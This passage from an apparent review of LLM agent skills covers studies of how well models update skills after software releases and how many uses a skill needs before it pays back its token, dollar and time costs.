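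Updating skills for whole software releases is harder. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, prepared skills for 57 software projects and gave six models the official changes for 105 new releases. A typical release made 92 lines of a project's skills wrong. The researchers picked releases likely to affect the skills, mostly in fast-moving AI software, so the study doesn't measure how often skills go out of date. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but 44% of the lines it changed weren't among the verified outdated ones. MiniMax M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance between missing outdated lines and changing other lines, with a combined score of 69.7%.

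Telling the models which files to edit raised their average score on the 20 hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. Duan and colleagues didn't run any tasks with the outdated or repaired skills, so the effect on agents' success is still unknown.

Many skills get no maintenance. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most software skills on the ClawHub marketplace never changed after their release, and 969 had only one version. Among maintained skills, *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports that details of the local set-up, such as file paths and version numbers, are the most likely to change. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that many edits refine or complete the instructions, while checks and advice on recovering from errors remain underdeveloped.

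### How many uses a skill needs to pay for itself

A skill pays for itself in tokens when its total savings exceed the cost of making and maintaining it:

```
reuses needed = (writing cost + upkeep) / saving per use
```

On SkillLearnBench, whose tasks agents rarely solve without skills, Zhong and colleagues counted 727,000 tokens per run without skills and 590,000 with expert-written ones, a saving of 137,000. Those counts leave out the work of writing the skills. If writing a skill took 5.6 million tokens, SkillGen's average on other benchmarks, it would take 41 uses to save that many. Ten small repairs at 10,000 tokens each would add less than one use. But testing a revision on ten tasks at 590,000 tokens each would raise the 5.6 million tokens to 11.5 million and the number of uses needed to 84.

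A person's time can cost much more. At SkillGen's average price per token, saving 137,000 tokens is worth about 20 cents. If an expert spent two hours on a skill at $60 an hour, and each use saved that many tokens, it would take about 600 uses to recover the $120 through token savings alone.

Tokens per success give a different picture.

| Skills on SkillLearnBench | Tokens per run | Success | Tokens per success |
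|---|---|---|---|
| None | 727,000 | 10.2% | 7.1 million |
| Model-written, with self-feedback | 390,000 | 31.1% | 1.3 million |
| Expert-written | 590,000 | 74.5% | 0.8 million |

The model-written skills save more tokens per run than the expert-written ones, perhaps partly because agents that fail can stop early. Agents with expert-written skills use the fewest tokens per success, saving over 6 million for each solved task. One success therefore saves enough to cover the average number of tokens SkillGen uses for writing. This savings estimate assumes that an agent without skills could retry until it succeeded and would know when it had. Without skills, the agent never succeeded on the benchmark's office-document and creative tasks, so retrying might not have helped, however many tokens it used.

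A skill can therefore be worth having even if it saves no tokens. The human-written coding skills that added about 131,000 tokens per task will never break even under the formula. But if they raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, each additional solved task would take about 1.3 million tokens, or about $2 at the same price, which is cheap for most paid work. If they don't raise the success rate, the extra tokens are wasted.

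*EvoClawBench* (2026) directly measured break-even points on 12 tasks for skills that models wrote before or after a run. Neither kind ever broke even on tokens or money, because runs that reused the skills used no fewer tokens and cost no less than runs without them. On time, skills written before a run broke even after 14 uses and those written after a run broke even after 9. Quality did not improve, with average scores of 79.8% for both kinds of skill and 81.0% without skills. The sample is tiny, however, and on four of the tasks an empty skill template scored 74.1%, well above the real skills (58.3% and 55.7%) and no skill at all (54.2%).

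The saving also depends on what the agent would do otherwise. In a test on ten of the projects in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, GPT-5.4 did equally well with the skills and with the source code, but used 52,000 tokens with the skills and 273,000 with the code. A set of skills that took 5.6 million tokens to write and saved 221,000 tokens per use would make up for the tokens spent writing it after 26 uses. If a new release makes the skills wrong before then, the owner has to use more tokens to repair them before recovering the original 5.6 million.
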